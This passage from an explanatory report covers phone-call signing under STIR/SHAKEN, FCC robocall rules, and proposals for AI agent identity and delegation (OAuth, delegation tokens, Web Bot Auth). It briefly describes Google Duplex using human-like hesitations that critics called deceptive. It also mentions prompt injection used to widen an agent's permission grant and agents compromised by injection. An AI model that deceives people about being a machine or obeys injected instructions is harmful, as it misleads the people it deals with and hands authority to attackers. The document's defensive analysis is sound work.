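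Progress has been uneven. In its May 2026 notice, the FCC quotes earlier TransNexus counts in which the share of calls that were signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025.

Calls between large phone companies are also far more likely to carry a signature than calls between small ones. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for more than 500 phone companies, reports that 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, carried a signature in 2025. Of that signed traffic, 93% had an A, or about 79% of all traffic between these carriers. Only 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers was signed. TNS attributes the gap to the smaller carriers' older networks. It sells a service for replacing them, but the FCC also considers old networks one of the main obstacles. If the operator of Maria's agent and the clinic it phones both use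 small phone companies, the clinic will probably receive no signature.

### Where signatures get lost

Older networks can't carry the signed data, so a call that passes through one loses its signature and doesn't get it back on returning to a modern network.

A call loses its signature if any link on its route is old. Suppose a call passes over four links, each with a one in ten chance of being old. Even if every company signs every call, the signature survives only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

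A company further along the route can sign the call again. FCC rules require the first intermediate company to do this if it receives an unsigned call directly from the originating company. But an intermediate company doesn't know the caller, so it can only give the call a C. Maria's bank might see a C on a call that started with an A, or nothing if the call then crossed another old link.

When a call loses its signature, phone companies may block it or label it as spam, even if the caller is honest. The loss may also help scammers. ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately sent over old links to remove the signature. Debt collectors have an interest here, since they want their own calls to get through, but the motive is plausible because a signature identifies the company that signed the call. Cost is a more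 innocent explanation, since phone companies often choose the cheapest route regardless of technology.

In April 2025 the FCC proposed extending call authentication to old networks. It asked whether any existing method for doing so met the legal requirements, and whether companies that hadn't finished upgrading should have to use one by a fixed date. The FCC would still prefer all companies to upgrade, since STIR/SHAKEN would then work without extra rules.

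The FCC cited an estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed at the start arrive unsigned. This is an upper limit at best, because it is the share of calls that reached TransNexus's customers without a signature, including some that were never signed.

That proposal was still pending in May 2026, when the FCC added three more:

- Phone companies could not deliberately send a call over an old link if they were able to use a modern one.
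- Companies in the middle or at the end of a route would have to block unsigned internet calls that use American numbers, except emergency calls. Companies that receive calls from abroad would be exempt.
- Every intermediate company that takes a call from an old network and passes it on over the internet would have to sign it.

The FCC recognises that the blocking rule would not apply to calls that arrive over old links, so a dishonest company might stop using modern links to avoid the rule.

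### Spoofed calls with an A

The best-known false attestations came from Lingo Telecom. In an August 2024 order, the FCC found that Lingo had given A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied, without checking, on its customer's certification that it had a verified association with the numbers it used.

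It is harder to say how common such cases are, because most of the figures in the FCC's notice come from companies or trade groups with a stake in the rules. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The association supports stricter rules because fraudsters impersonate banks and banks want customers to answer their genuine calls. The finding doesn't show that more than half of the calls were falsely attested, because a B doesn't certify the caller's right to the number, so a phone company can correctly give one to a spoofed call. The FCC doesn't report how many of the calls had an A.

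Numeracle, which sells identity checks and verified caller names to businesses, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls carry an A attestation. It also argues that phone companies can't be trusted to check callers themselves, which would leave more work for companies like Numeracle. The FCC repeats the figure without explaining how Numeracle identified the illegal calls.

The clearest evidence comes from TNS's data on calls that displayed invalid numbers. Nobody can have a right to use such a number, so an A on one of these calls is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls with invalid numbers, while the other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. TNS also has an interest, because it sells software that detects suspicious calls, but the definitions behind this measure are hard to dispute.

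### How much an A should reassure the bank

In August 2026, according to TransNexus, 3.2% of all calls were robocalls, compared with 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. If "all calls" includes the unsigned ones, 1,000 calls would break down like this:

1. There are 32 robocalls among the 1,000.
2. An A appears on 338 calls, and 1.6% of these, or about 5, are robocalls.
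3. The other 662 calls include the remaining 27 robocalls.

The bank should expect 32 robocalls in every 1,000 calls overall, and 16 in every 1,000 calls with an A. An A therefore halves the risk, but because the risk was already small, the share of calls that are not robocalls rises only from 96.8% to 98.4%. If the bank answered only calls with an A, then out of every 1,000 calls it would turn away 27 robocalls and 635 other calls, or about 24 other calls for each robocall.

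These figures also leave out the caller the bank should worry about most, a thief who impersonates Maria. He needs only one call, and if he makes it himself, it doesn't count as a robocall.

It can be true both that only 1.6% of calls with an A are robocalls and that 48% of illegal calls have an A, because the two figures are shares of different groups of calls. To compare them, the bank would need to know what share of robocalls carry an A. That share is about 5 out of 32, or 17%, in the example, but about 31% if TransNexus's 3.2% covers only signed calls.

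Both results are still well below Numeracle's 48%. The difference matters because 33.8% of all calls have an A, so an A would be a bad sign if 48% of the illegal calls in the same traffic had one. But TransNexus counted robocalls, while Numeracle counted illegal calls. These categories only partly overlap, since some robocalls are legal, such as a clinic's appointment reminders, and some fraudsters dial by hand. TransNexus's figures also cover calls to its customers' networks in August 2026, whereas Numeracle's figure is at least ten months older and may leave out unsigned calls. If it does, it should be compared with the share of signed calls that have an A, about 62%, which would make an A a mildly good sign again. So the bank can't use the 48% to work out how likely it is that a particular call with an A is illegal.

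The name of the signing company may be more useful than the grade. TransNexus found that the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August. ZipDX, a phone company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers account for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The FCC's robocall database listed about 10,900 companies in April 2026, so 45 is roughly 0.4% of them. The designers of SHAKEN expected phone companies to build reputations from the calls they signed, and the companies receiving those calls to use the reputations in deciding how to treat them.

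### Why phone companies vouch for bad callers

A phone company grades its own customers, and it usually earns more when they make more calls. Web certificate authorities (CAs) have a similar conflict of interest, because the applicants they check also pay them. The FCC suspects that some phone companies offer a better grade to customers who buy another product, but it has asked for evidence and doesn't claim to have any.

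The companies that carry a call onward earn money from it too. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco. Investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to SK Teleco and told the companies carrying those calls, but they kept accepting calls from it.

Resellers also hide callers from the company that signs the call. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls, has found groups of phone companies that appear to be one business under several names. If other companies stop accepting calls from one of them, the owner can use another. According to the bankers' association, many foreign scammers set up an American phone company to place their calls. When the victim answers, a second internet call connects them to a call centre abroad. The first call starts in the United States, so nobody treats it as foreign.

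In other cases the A is correct and the caller is still a criminal. A fraudster can rent a number like any other customer, and the phone company that assigned it can then truthfully say that the number is his. TNS also describes SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards and place calls on a mobile network as if from ordinary phones. These calls can get an A as well. A thief could rent a number for his own AI agent and have it phone the bank as "Maria's assistant". The A would be accurate about the number, just as a phishing site's certificate is accurate about its domain.

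### What signatures are good for

STIR/SHAKEN is most useful for tracing calls, and its supporters can argue that nobody designed it to judge callers. If the original signature survives, investigators can go straight to the company that signed the call instead of questioning every company on the route. ZipDX reported that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces.

Signatures also make it harder for a phone company to deny its part in a call or blame someone else on the route. Lingo's false attestations misled the companies that received the calls, but they also recorded that Lingo had vouched for the numbers.

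Blocking software also uses the grades, along with signs such as how many calls a number makes and how short they are. Robocalls are almost five times as common among TransNexus's C-grade calls as among its A-grade calls. The grade alone is too weak a signal to justify blocking a call, but it helps software that weighs many signals. A false A therefore makes the software more likely to let a bad call through.

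Americans still reported losing $948 million to phone fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that the FCC cites. This total can't show whether call signing has failed, because nobody knows how much people would have lost without it.

### The proposed checks on other phone companies

One set of proposals in the FCC's May 2026 notice covers what a phone company must know about its upstream providers, the companies that hand calls to it directly. The current rule tells it to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that they aren't using its network for a high volume of illegal traffic, and lets it decide how. The FCC wants to drop the reference to high volume, so that the duty covers every illegal call, and to set minimum checks:

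1. **Collect information.** The upstream company would have to give its legal name, a real business address, copies of its managers' identity documents and the names of everyone who owns 10% or more of it. It would also have to disclose whether another phone company had refused to serve it.
2. **Review its record.** This includes its entry in the robocall database, its token for signing calls and any FCC enforcement action against it.
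3. **Verify the answers.** Someone would have to speak to an owner or manager, and look for warning signs such as stock photos of supposed staff or a website copied from another company.
4. **Monitor its calls.** The phone company would watch for suspicious patterns and false attestations.
5. **Act on the results.** It would have to refuse or end service if it had reasonable grounds to think that the company was sending illegal calls or was likely to.

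The FCC argues that checks like these are practical because there are far fewer phone companies than callers. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024. In a separate notice from April 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how phone companies should identify their customers.

Fines would start at $2,500 for each call that resulted from a failure to make the upstream checks, and at $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation. At $1,000 per call, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost it about $4 million.

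The main danger is that a phone company might cut off an honest competitor, or misjudge a small one, and leave that company's customers without service. The FCC would require any decision to cut off a company to be objectively reasonable, and the upstream company would have to get five business days' notice. The FCC would leave the companies to settle disputes, although it asks whether it should set up a formal process. Phone companies would also have to keep the identity documents for at least four years, which would create new stores of sensitive data to protect.

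### Who should choose the grade

The FCC's proposed attestation rules would let a company give a call an A or a B only if it had carried out the required checks on its customer. They would also ban deliberately grading a call too high or too low. A company may have a reason to grade too low because, according to ZipDX, calls with low grades can attract less scrutiny.

Under the FCC's plan, the company that serves the caller would choose the grade. If Maria's agent uses a reseller, the larger company that signs the reseller's calls might then have to give an A it can't check. The FCC has described small resellers as a likelier source of illegal robocalls, and it asks whether the larger company should keep the final say on the grade.

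Stricter grading could also harm honest services that make calls for other people. Convo provides video relay, in which sign-language interpreters handle phone calls for deaf people. Convo's phone company told it that its users' calls would get a C, and Convo fears that other companies will block them or mark them as spam. Yet relay services need FCC certification, and their users must prove their identity and address. Sorenson, another relay company, wants every call from a certified service to get an A automatically. The FCC asks whether criminals could exploit such a rule. An AI agent's operator would face the same difficulty and have a weaker case for an A, because it has no comparable certification and may not have checked who its users are.

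### Verified caller names

Some phone companies mark calls with A-level attestation as verified on the recipient's phone, but the mark doesn't identify the caller. In October 2025 the FCC proposed a rule that would let phone companies show the mark only together with a verified caller name.

A business that wants its name displayed through a scheme run by the wireless trade association CTIA must list all the numbers it will use and formally declare that it has the right to use them. The scheme checks the numbers against outside databases.

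TNS, which sells a caller-name service, told the FCC to fix the A grades before relying on them to decide when to display a name. A false A could be more convincing with a name beside it. ACA International warned that dishonest phone companies might knowingly pass on false names. An accurate name can mislead too, as the Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc showed on the web. If Maria's agent phoned the clinic, the verified name would probably be the operator's, which would not prove that Maria had asked for the call.

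### Enforcement and new rules in autumn 2026

In September, 49 attorneys general backed the May proposals in the public consultation, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026). They urged the FCC to adopt the five kinds of upstream check and to require reviews on more occasions. No final order had come to light by early December 2026. The FCC proposed that the rules take effect at least 12 months after it publishes an order, so phone companies are unlikely to have to follow them before the end of 2027.

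In July, the FCC proposed further changes in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). A phone company may accept calls directly only from companies listed in this database, so removing a company cuts off its calls. However, the FCC suspects that some of the more than 11,000 entries are dummies that criminals keep ready so they can start sending calls quickly. It wants to require more information from companies and make it harder for those it removes to return. These proposals also seemed undecided in November, when the attorneys general offered their suggestions (Law360, *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*).

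Meanwhile the FCC used its existing powers. In October it ordered phone companies to block calls from Digital Solutions, a company that had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls or correct faults in its FCC certification, according to *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026).

On 19 November the FCC adopted final rules on how phone companies obtain numbers. Internet phone companies, including those that already have permission, now need new national security certifications to get American numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The vote also barred several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). These rules may stop some criminals from setting up as phone companies to get numbers. But a fraudster who rents a number from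 an approved company doesn't need direct access, and his calls can still get an A attestation.

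## The first AI callers and the first delegation proposals

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an AI system that sounded human when it phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Critics objected that it didn't identify itself as a machine, and Google promised that it would. But a bank that knows a caller is a machine still doesn't know what the machine is authorized to do. In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed credentials that could identify an agent and prove its authority.

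### Google Duplex

Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that Duplex could talk only about the few tasks Google had trained it for. If a booking was too complicated, it passed the call to a human operator. It also said "hmm" and "uh" while processing, because Google's user studies had found that these sounds made conversations seem more natural.

At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played a recording of Google Duplex calling a receptionist who had no idea she was talking to a machine, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and said Duplex's hesitations were there to deceive. Google replied within days that it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in", Fortune (2018) reported.

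Duplex's calls in the tests that followed began with words like "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." Google kept the hesitations in Duplex's speech because too many people had hung up on a plainly artificial voice. A year later, call-centre staff started about 25% of the calls, and 15% needed human help, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019).

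Google's current callers announce that they are an automated system from Google, calling on behalf of a user (TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*). They can ask local shops what is in stock (Google, 2025), and a business can opt out by telling the caller or changing a setting. In September 2026 Google introduced Call for Me, which lets paying Gemini users in the US with a Pixel 11 phone have its AI go through phone menus and wait on hold. The user can read a live transcript and join at any point. According to *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026), the user has to step in for any financial transaction or health information. Google has avoided the problem of proving an agent's authority by limiting what its agent can do. If Maria used it to change her rent payment, she would probably have to take over the call, and the clerk could then check her identity in the usual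 way.

### Duties to disclose

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Using a bot doesn't break the law if its artificial identity is clearly disclosed. But the law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it is a poor fit for phone calls.

In February 2024, the month after robocallers imitated Joe Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone marketing. Callers therefore generally need consent before using one to call a mobile or home phone. The rule mostly doesn't cover calls to ordinary business lines, such as a clinic's. In August 2024 the FCC proposed also requiring callers to disclose at the start of a call that it is AI-generated.

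If an AI system deals directly with people, the EU's AI Act requires the company to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one.

A caller that says "I am an AI" has answered none of the bank's five questions. Google's announcement also names an operator, but any caller can claim to be from Google, and "a user" could be anyone. A restaurant can accept that because it risks only an empty table. Maria's bank can't change a payment just because the caller sounds honest and says it is an AI.

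### Agents that log in as their users

On the web, an agent didn't have to prove its authority if it could pass for its user. Budgeting services had long asked customers for their bank passwords so that software could log in and copy the transactions. AI agents can also log in with the user's password, or they can use a session that is already open. When Maria logs in, the bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a random value that the browser sends back with each request so that she doesn't have to type her password again. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the bank treats its requests as Maria's.

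This is appealing largely because it needs no cooperation from the bank. But whether the agent uses Maria's password or her cookie, the bank can't apply her $1,000 limit or record that an agent made the change. To stop the agent, she may have to change her password and end her open sessions, which could also cut off other services she still wants to use.

The site may also treat the agent as more capable than it is. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can read only text. It bases its diagnosis on the text, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use all the information. With information about this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

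### How OAuth replaces the password

The internet standards body IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012. It lets a user give one online service limited access to another without sharing a password. For example, an airline can give a calendar service a token that allows it to read a traveller's itinerary. With Maria's bank, it would work like this:

1. The agent makes up a long random secret and opens the bank's login page in Maria's browser. It sends the bank its registered name, the permission it wants and a digest of the secret.
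2. Maria logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never sees her password.
3. The bank shows her what the agent wants, such as permission to change payment 14 to at most $1,000 a month, and she approves.
4. The bank sends her browser back to the agent's web address with a one-time code.
5. The agent sends the bank the code and the secret. The bank works out the secret's digest, and if it matches the one from step 1, it gives the agent an access token.
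6. The agent sends the token with its request to raise the payment to $980. The bank checks what the token permits and makes the change.

A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret, and he has at most the digest. OAuth 2.1, an updated version, requires this protection.

The bank can now enforce the limit, record which application made the request and cancel the token without affecting Maria's password. The token can also keep working while she is offline. But the bank can only offer permissions that its software supports. If the only choice is "make payments", Maria has to grant far more than she wants. The token also doesn't work at a clinic, which would need its own login page and approval from Maria. And the registered name may identify an application with a million users without distinguishing one user's agent from another's.

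### An ID for each conversation

To make such distinctions possible, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier, along with other information or links to it. They suggested starting with a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history.

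An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the bank, which encryption in transit would prevent, or forge one in a well-known company's name, which the issuer's signature would prevent. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent that, the issuer would have to bind the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues leave open how the bank should decide whether to trust the issuer, which was also the hard part for web certificates.

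In one of their scenarios, a criminal has an agent create several others to make scam calls. The telephone service stores each caller's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, police can follow the IDs back to the first agent and ask its operator who the user was. Chan and colleagues concede that police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The criminal could also make the calls with his own agents, without IDs, unless telephone services refused to connect them.

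Like call signing, these IDs would therefore mainly help people find out who was responsible. They would be less useful for judging an agent's reputation, because a user whose agent has misbehaved can start a new session with a clean record and avoid a link to the old one by copying the conversation across. An ID also would not show that Maria had asked for anything. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

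### Three linked tokens

The design that South and colleagues published in January 2025 adds the missing grant. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many sites use for buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The company that confirms the user's identity is called an OpenID Provider. Maria would log in to her provider, register her agent there and sign a grant. The agent would then carry three tokens:

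- The **user ID token** identifies Maria. Her provider signs it, as it does for an ordinary login.
- The **agent ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, its limitations and the system it runs on.
- The **delegation token** contains Maria's grant. She signs it herself, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by their digests.

South and colleagues don't fix a list of fields for the delegation token. In plain words, Maria's might look like this:

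```
User ID token:      digest 5c1e...
Agent ID token:     digest 90ab...
Permitted action:   change the amount of payment 14
Payee:              no change
Maximum:            $1,000 a month
Valid until:        31 January
Cancellation check: id.example/grants/77
Signature:          made with Maria's private key
```

When the agent asks for $980, the bank would make these checks:

1. It verifies the signature on the user ID token, confirms that it accepts the provider, and matches the person to a customer.
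2. It verifies the agent ID token and asks the agent to sign a fresh random number with its own private key. Otherwise, anyone who copied the three tokens could use them.
3. It works out the digests of both ID tokens and compares them with those in the delegation token. If a thief has substituted his own agent's token, the digests won't match.
4. It verifies Maria's signature on the delegation token. An ordinary ID token doesn't contain the user's public key, so the provider would also have to confirm which key is hers.
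5. It compares the request with the limits. The payment and payee are right, and $980 is below $1,000.
6. It checks the date and asks the cancellation address whether the grant is still in force.

If the server at the cancellation address doesn't respond, the bank can refuse the request, because a rent change can usually wait an hour. This is stricter than how browsers handled revoked certificates.

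Together these checks cover all five questions. Maria's bank could get most of the same answers from OAuth, since it knows Maria and can issue its own token. The three tokens would be more helpful to a clinic or shop, which could use them to check a grant it had no part in making. Maria's signature would also be useful in a dispute with the bank, because the bank couldn't have produced it without her key. With ordinary OAuth, the main evidence that she approved something is the bank's own record.

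### From plain language to rules

Maria isn't going to write a list of fields, so South and colleagues would let her describe the grant in plain language and have an AI model translate it into rules. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write folders about "projectAlpha" but not financial ones. The model lists the project's folders as permitted and the folder "financials2023" as forbidden. The user corrects the list if necessary and approves it, and ordinary software enforces it from then on.

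The first delegation proposals would rely mainly on limiting which resources an agent can use, such as folders or accounts, rather than which tasks it can do, such as "draft a financial report". A service could also accept only requests in a fixed format. If a bank's form for agents has fields for a payment number and an amount but none for a payee, the agent can't change the payee through that form.

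South and colleagues also list weaknesses in this approach. The translation may be wrong, and the user may not notice, especially if the rules are long. An attacker might use prompt injection on the model that writes the rules and get a broader grant than the user intended. They suggest keeping instructions about limits separate from ordinary chat, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. Rules also go out of date. If someone adds a folder called "financials2024", a rule that forbids only "financials2023" won't protect it. It would be safer to forbid everything the user hasn't explicitly allowed.

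Rules limit the damage from mistakes but can't prevent all of them. Maria's $1,000 limit would stop the agent from setting the rent at $1,980 but not at $1,000, which would cost her an extra $20 a month until she noticed.

### How far existing standards reach

In October 2025 South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. They examined what the existing standards could already do and concluded that OAuth 2.1 works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present. For instance, an employee's assistant can query the company's customer database and project software because both trust the same login system and the same administrators set the permissions.

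OAuth works less well when an agent moves between organisations, runs for days without its user or serves several people at once. Suppose a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat. It can access everyone's salary because the director can, and it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. OAuth was built for one user at a time and has no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the chat may see.

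Even the agent's name can be unreliable. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, initially had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth and let any program register itself automatically, which is convenient but can leave a service with thousands of clients and no person accountable for them. To remedy this, some have proposed that the agent use a web address as its name and publish its details there. The service would then know which domain the agent belongs to but, as with a website certificate, might not know who owns the domain.

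*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also recommends replacing impersonation with tokens that name both the user and the agent. The bank's log could then show that Maria authorized the change and that her agent made it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposed standard fields for this kind of information. Such tokens don't help when an agent clicks through the bank's website in Maria's own session, because the agent never asks for one. As long as using her session is easier than requesting a token, the bank will need another way to recognise agents in its web traffic.

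### Too many requests or too much authority

An AI agent moving an advertising budget between campaigns may need to take hundreds of separate actions within seconds. If a person had to approve 300 of them at five seconds each, it would take 25 minutes, and by the end they would probably be approving everything without reading it. Security researchers call this consent fatigue. Approving more actions in advance would reduce the number of requests, but broader permission would let a mistaken or hijacked agent do more harm.

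The OpenID paper proposes letting software approve routine actions within set limits and ask the user only about unusual ones. An existing standard called CIBA can deliver these requests. If the landlord's letter put the rent at $1,050, the bank could send the new amount to Maria's phone, and the agent could do other work until she answered. Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. That is true if people have to approve every action, but it is much less of a problem if they see only the exceptions. The harder part is deciding what counts as an exception. If the bank sets the threshold too low, Maria gets too many messages, and if it sets it too high, a dangerous request may go through without her approval.

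A grant can also limit how many times the agent may act. Maria's errand needs only one change, so the bank could cancel the permission as soon as the agent has used it. A thief who stole the token after that couldn't raise the rent again, even if a later cancellation message got lost. Single-use permission works well for errands but not for an agent that manages someone's finances all year. For organisations, Blackburn and colleagues propose checking the agent's authority in the organisation's current records every time it acts, so that any change to that authority takes effect at the next request.

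### What the identity provider learns

South and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives OpenID Providers a lot of information. If the bank, the clinic and a pharmacy all check tokens with the same provider, that provider can see which services Maria's agent uses and when. It can give each service a different identifier for her, which stops the services from matching their records about her, but the provider can still link all the identifiers to Maria.

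Verifiable credentials, another kind of signed statement, would reduce this problem. Maria's agent could hold the credential itself and show the pharmacy only the facts it needs, often without contacting the provider. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy but say it would take more work to match OpenID Connect's established methods for renewing and cancelling tokens. Checking whether a credential has been cancelled can also reveal when and where someone uses it, as browsers' queries to certificate authorities did.

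The provider also has a lot of power. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as providers for their own agents and register them automatically, which would spare users some work. But the same company would then run the agent, vouch for the user and perhaps keep the user's signing key. If it did all three, the bank would be relying on that company's word that Maria had agreed, much as it relies on a phone company's word when a call arrives with an A. An intruder who took over the provider could do even more damage. If the bank learns Maria's public key only from the provider, the intruder could present his own key as hers and sign a grant that passes every check. The bank can protect its existing customers by recording their keys itself, for example when they visit a branch, but a clinic that has never dealt with Maria can't do the same.

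## Signing an agent's web requests

When an agent uses a bank's website through its user's login, the bank receives ordinary web requests and may not notice that software sent them. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from an IETF working group, would let the agent's operator sign each request. The signature would identify the operator, but not the customer the agent is working for. Signing is voluntary, and operators have a reason to avoid it because many sites block visitors identified as AI agents.

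### Names and address lists

A web request usually includes a User-Agent line, in which the visiting program gives its name, such as ChatGPT-User for OpenAI's page fetcher. Any program can put any name there, just as internet callers could once put anything in a call's "From" line. Identifying the program can also conflict with the line's other use, which is getting pages to display properly. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current Web Bot Auth draft, gives the example of an agent built on Chrome's engine, which may need to present itself as Chrome even though sites are meant to be able to tell it apart.

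Many operators therefore also publish the IP addresses their agents use, and sites check visitors against the list. An address is harder to fake than a name, but the lists are confusing when an operator rents servers, because the cloud company publishes the addresses as its own, the operator publishes them again, and little connects either list to whoever is renting the server. An operator can buy its own addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. Lists don't help with an agent that runs in Maria's browser, because its requests come from her home connection.

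An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site. That works for a few partners, but not for an agent that may visit any site on the web.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses the same kind of signature as the rent example at the start, but the site finds the public key by itself:

1. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a directory, at a fixed place on its website.
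2. The agent signs its request with the private key and adds three headers, which are lines of information at the top of a web request.
3. The bank reads the operator's web address from one of the headers and fetches the directory.
4. It finds the right key, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. It keeps a copy of the directory, so that it doesn't have to fetch it for every request.

If Maria's agent wanted to look at her rent payment, its request might look like this:

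```
GET /payments/14 HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1799744400;
                 expires=1799748000;
                 keyid="7c41d0";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:pX9k...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page at bank.example. The three headers do the following:

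- `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. Until the bank has found a matching key there, the address is only a claim, and the draft forbids sites to base any decision on it.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers. Here that is `@authority`, which means the name of the bank's site, and the `Signature-Agent` header, so nobody can substitute another operator's address. The two times count seconds since the start of 1970 and are an hour apart. The `keyid` is a digest of the public key, which tells the bank which key in the directory to use, and the `tag` marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature.
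- `Signature` contains the signature itself, shortened here.

The bank must store each key under the address that supplied it. If it looked up keys by `keyid` alone, a thief whose key it had already fetched from thief.example could sign a request with that key, put agents.example in the header, and have the bank record the request as coming from Maria's operator. The operator couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the bank would never look at the operator's directory.

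### Replay and stolen keys

Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until the signature expires, anyone who captures the headers in the example can attach them to a different request to the same bank, because the signature covers the site's name but not the page or the contents of the message. A thief who found them in a leaked log could add them to a request to raise the rent to $1,980, and the signature check would still pass. He would also need Maria's login or an access token, since the signature doesn't give access to her account. If he had one, the bank's records would attribute the change to her agent's operator.

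To prevent this, the agent can also sign the type of request, the full address and a digest of the contents, and the bank can ask for a nonce. The draft makes all of these optional. Most automated traffic only reads pages, and a required digest would force agents to hold every message in memory before sending it. Nonces are also hard for a large site to check, because it has to share its record of used ones among all its servers.

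A Web Bot Auth signature that covers only the site's name survives routine changes to the request on the way, but it is easier to reuse than one that covers more of the request. The first standard for signing calls covered far more, so routine changes broke its signatures. For a payment, the bank should refuse requests whose signatures lack the wider coverage.

If someone steals the operator's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. The draft has no revocation messages, so each site keeps accepting the stolen key until its copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the draft's example settings. If the directory doesn't respond, a site should keep its copy so that one operator's outage doesn't disable its agents everywhere. Browser makers had the same worry about CAs' servers, so they let pages load when a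 revocation check got no answer.

### What the bank still doesn't know

Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The bank learns only that the signer holds a key that agents.example has published. A criminal can register a domain and publish keys too. An operator with a bad record can move to a new domain, and the draft includes nothing to stop this, because the protocol is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. An agent compromised by a prompt injection still produces valid signatures.

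The signature also doesn't distinguish Maria's agent from those of the operator's other customers, which may all sign with the same key. This is partly deliberate, since a key tied to one person would let every site track her. Web Bot Auth therefore only partly answers the bank's first question, about the software and its operator, and doesn't answer the other four.

A domain-only website certificate has much the same limits. It shows that a site controls its domain, while Web Bot Auth shows that a visitor's key belongs to a domain. Web Bot Auth also depends on website certificates, because the bank trusts the directory only after checking the certificate for agents.example. An attacker with a false certificate for that domain, like those DigiNotar's intruder made, could supply his own keys if he could also divert the bank's connection. The safeguards that browser makers built after 2011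 can help prevent this, but only if the bank's software applies them when it fetches a directory.

Lookalike domains are less of a danger to software than to people, unless an employee adds one to the bank's list of approved operators.

Unlike a client certificate, a Web Bot Auth key doesn't need a certificate authority's signature, and the request can pass through intermediaries without losing its proof of origin. This makes it easy for a small operator to start signing requests.

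### Where the draft stands

The September 2026 version is the first to carry the working group's name. It is a work in progress and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The draft explains how to handle an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header that existing deployments still send, so some operators already sign requests. Cloudflare runs a demonstration server that uses the protocol.

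A site can check signatures itself or leave this to a company like Cloudflare that handles traffic between the site and its visitors. Relying on such companies could spread the checks quickly, because Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the popular sites in a study of how websites treat AI agents. The two companies would also have a lot of influence over which agents can reach those sites.

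The draft advises that during the changeover, sites distinguish between valid signatures, invalid signatures, and signatures they cannot check, for instance because the directory is down. An unsigned request could come from a person or any kind of agent, so a site cannot infer anything about the sender from it.

### What it costs to declare a name

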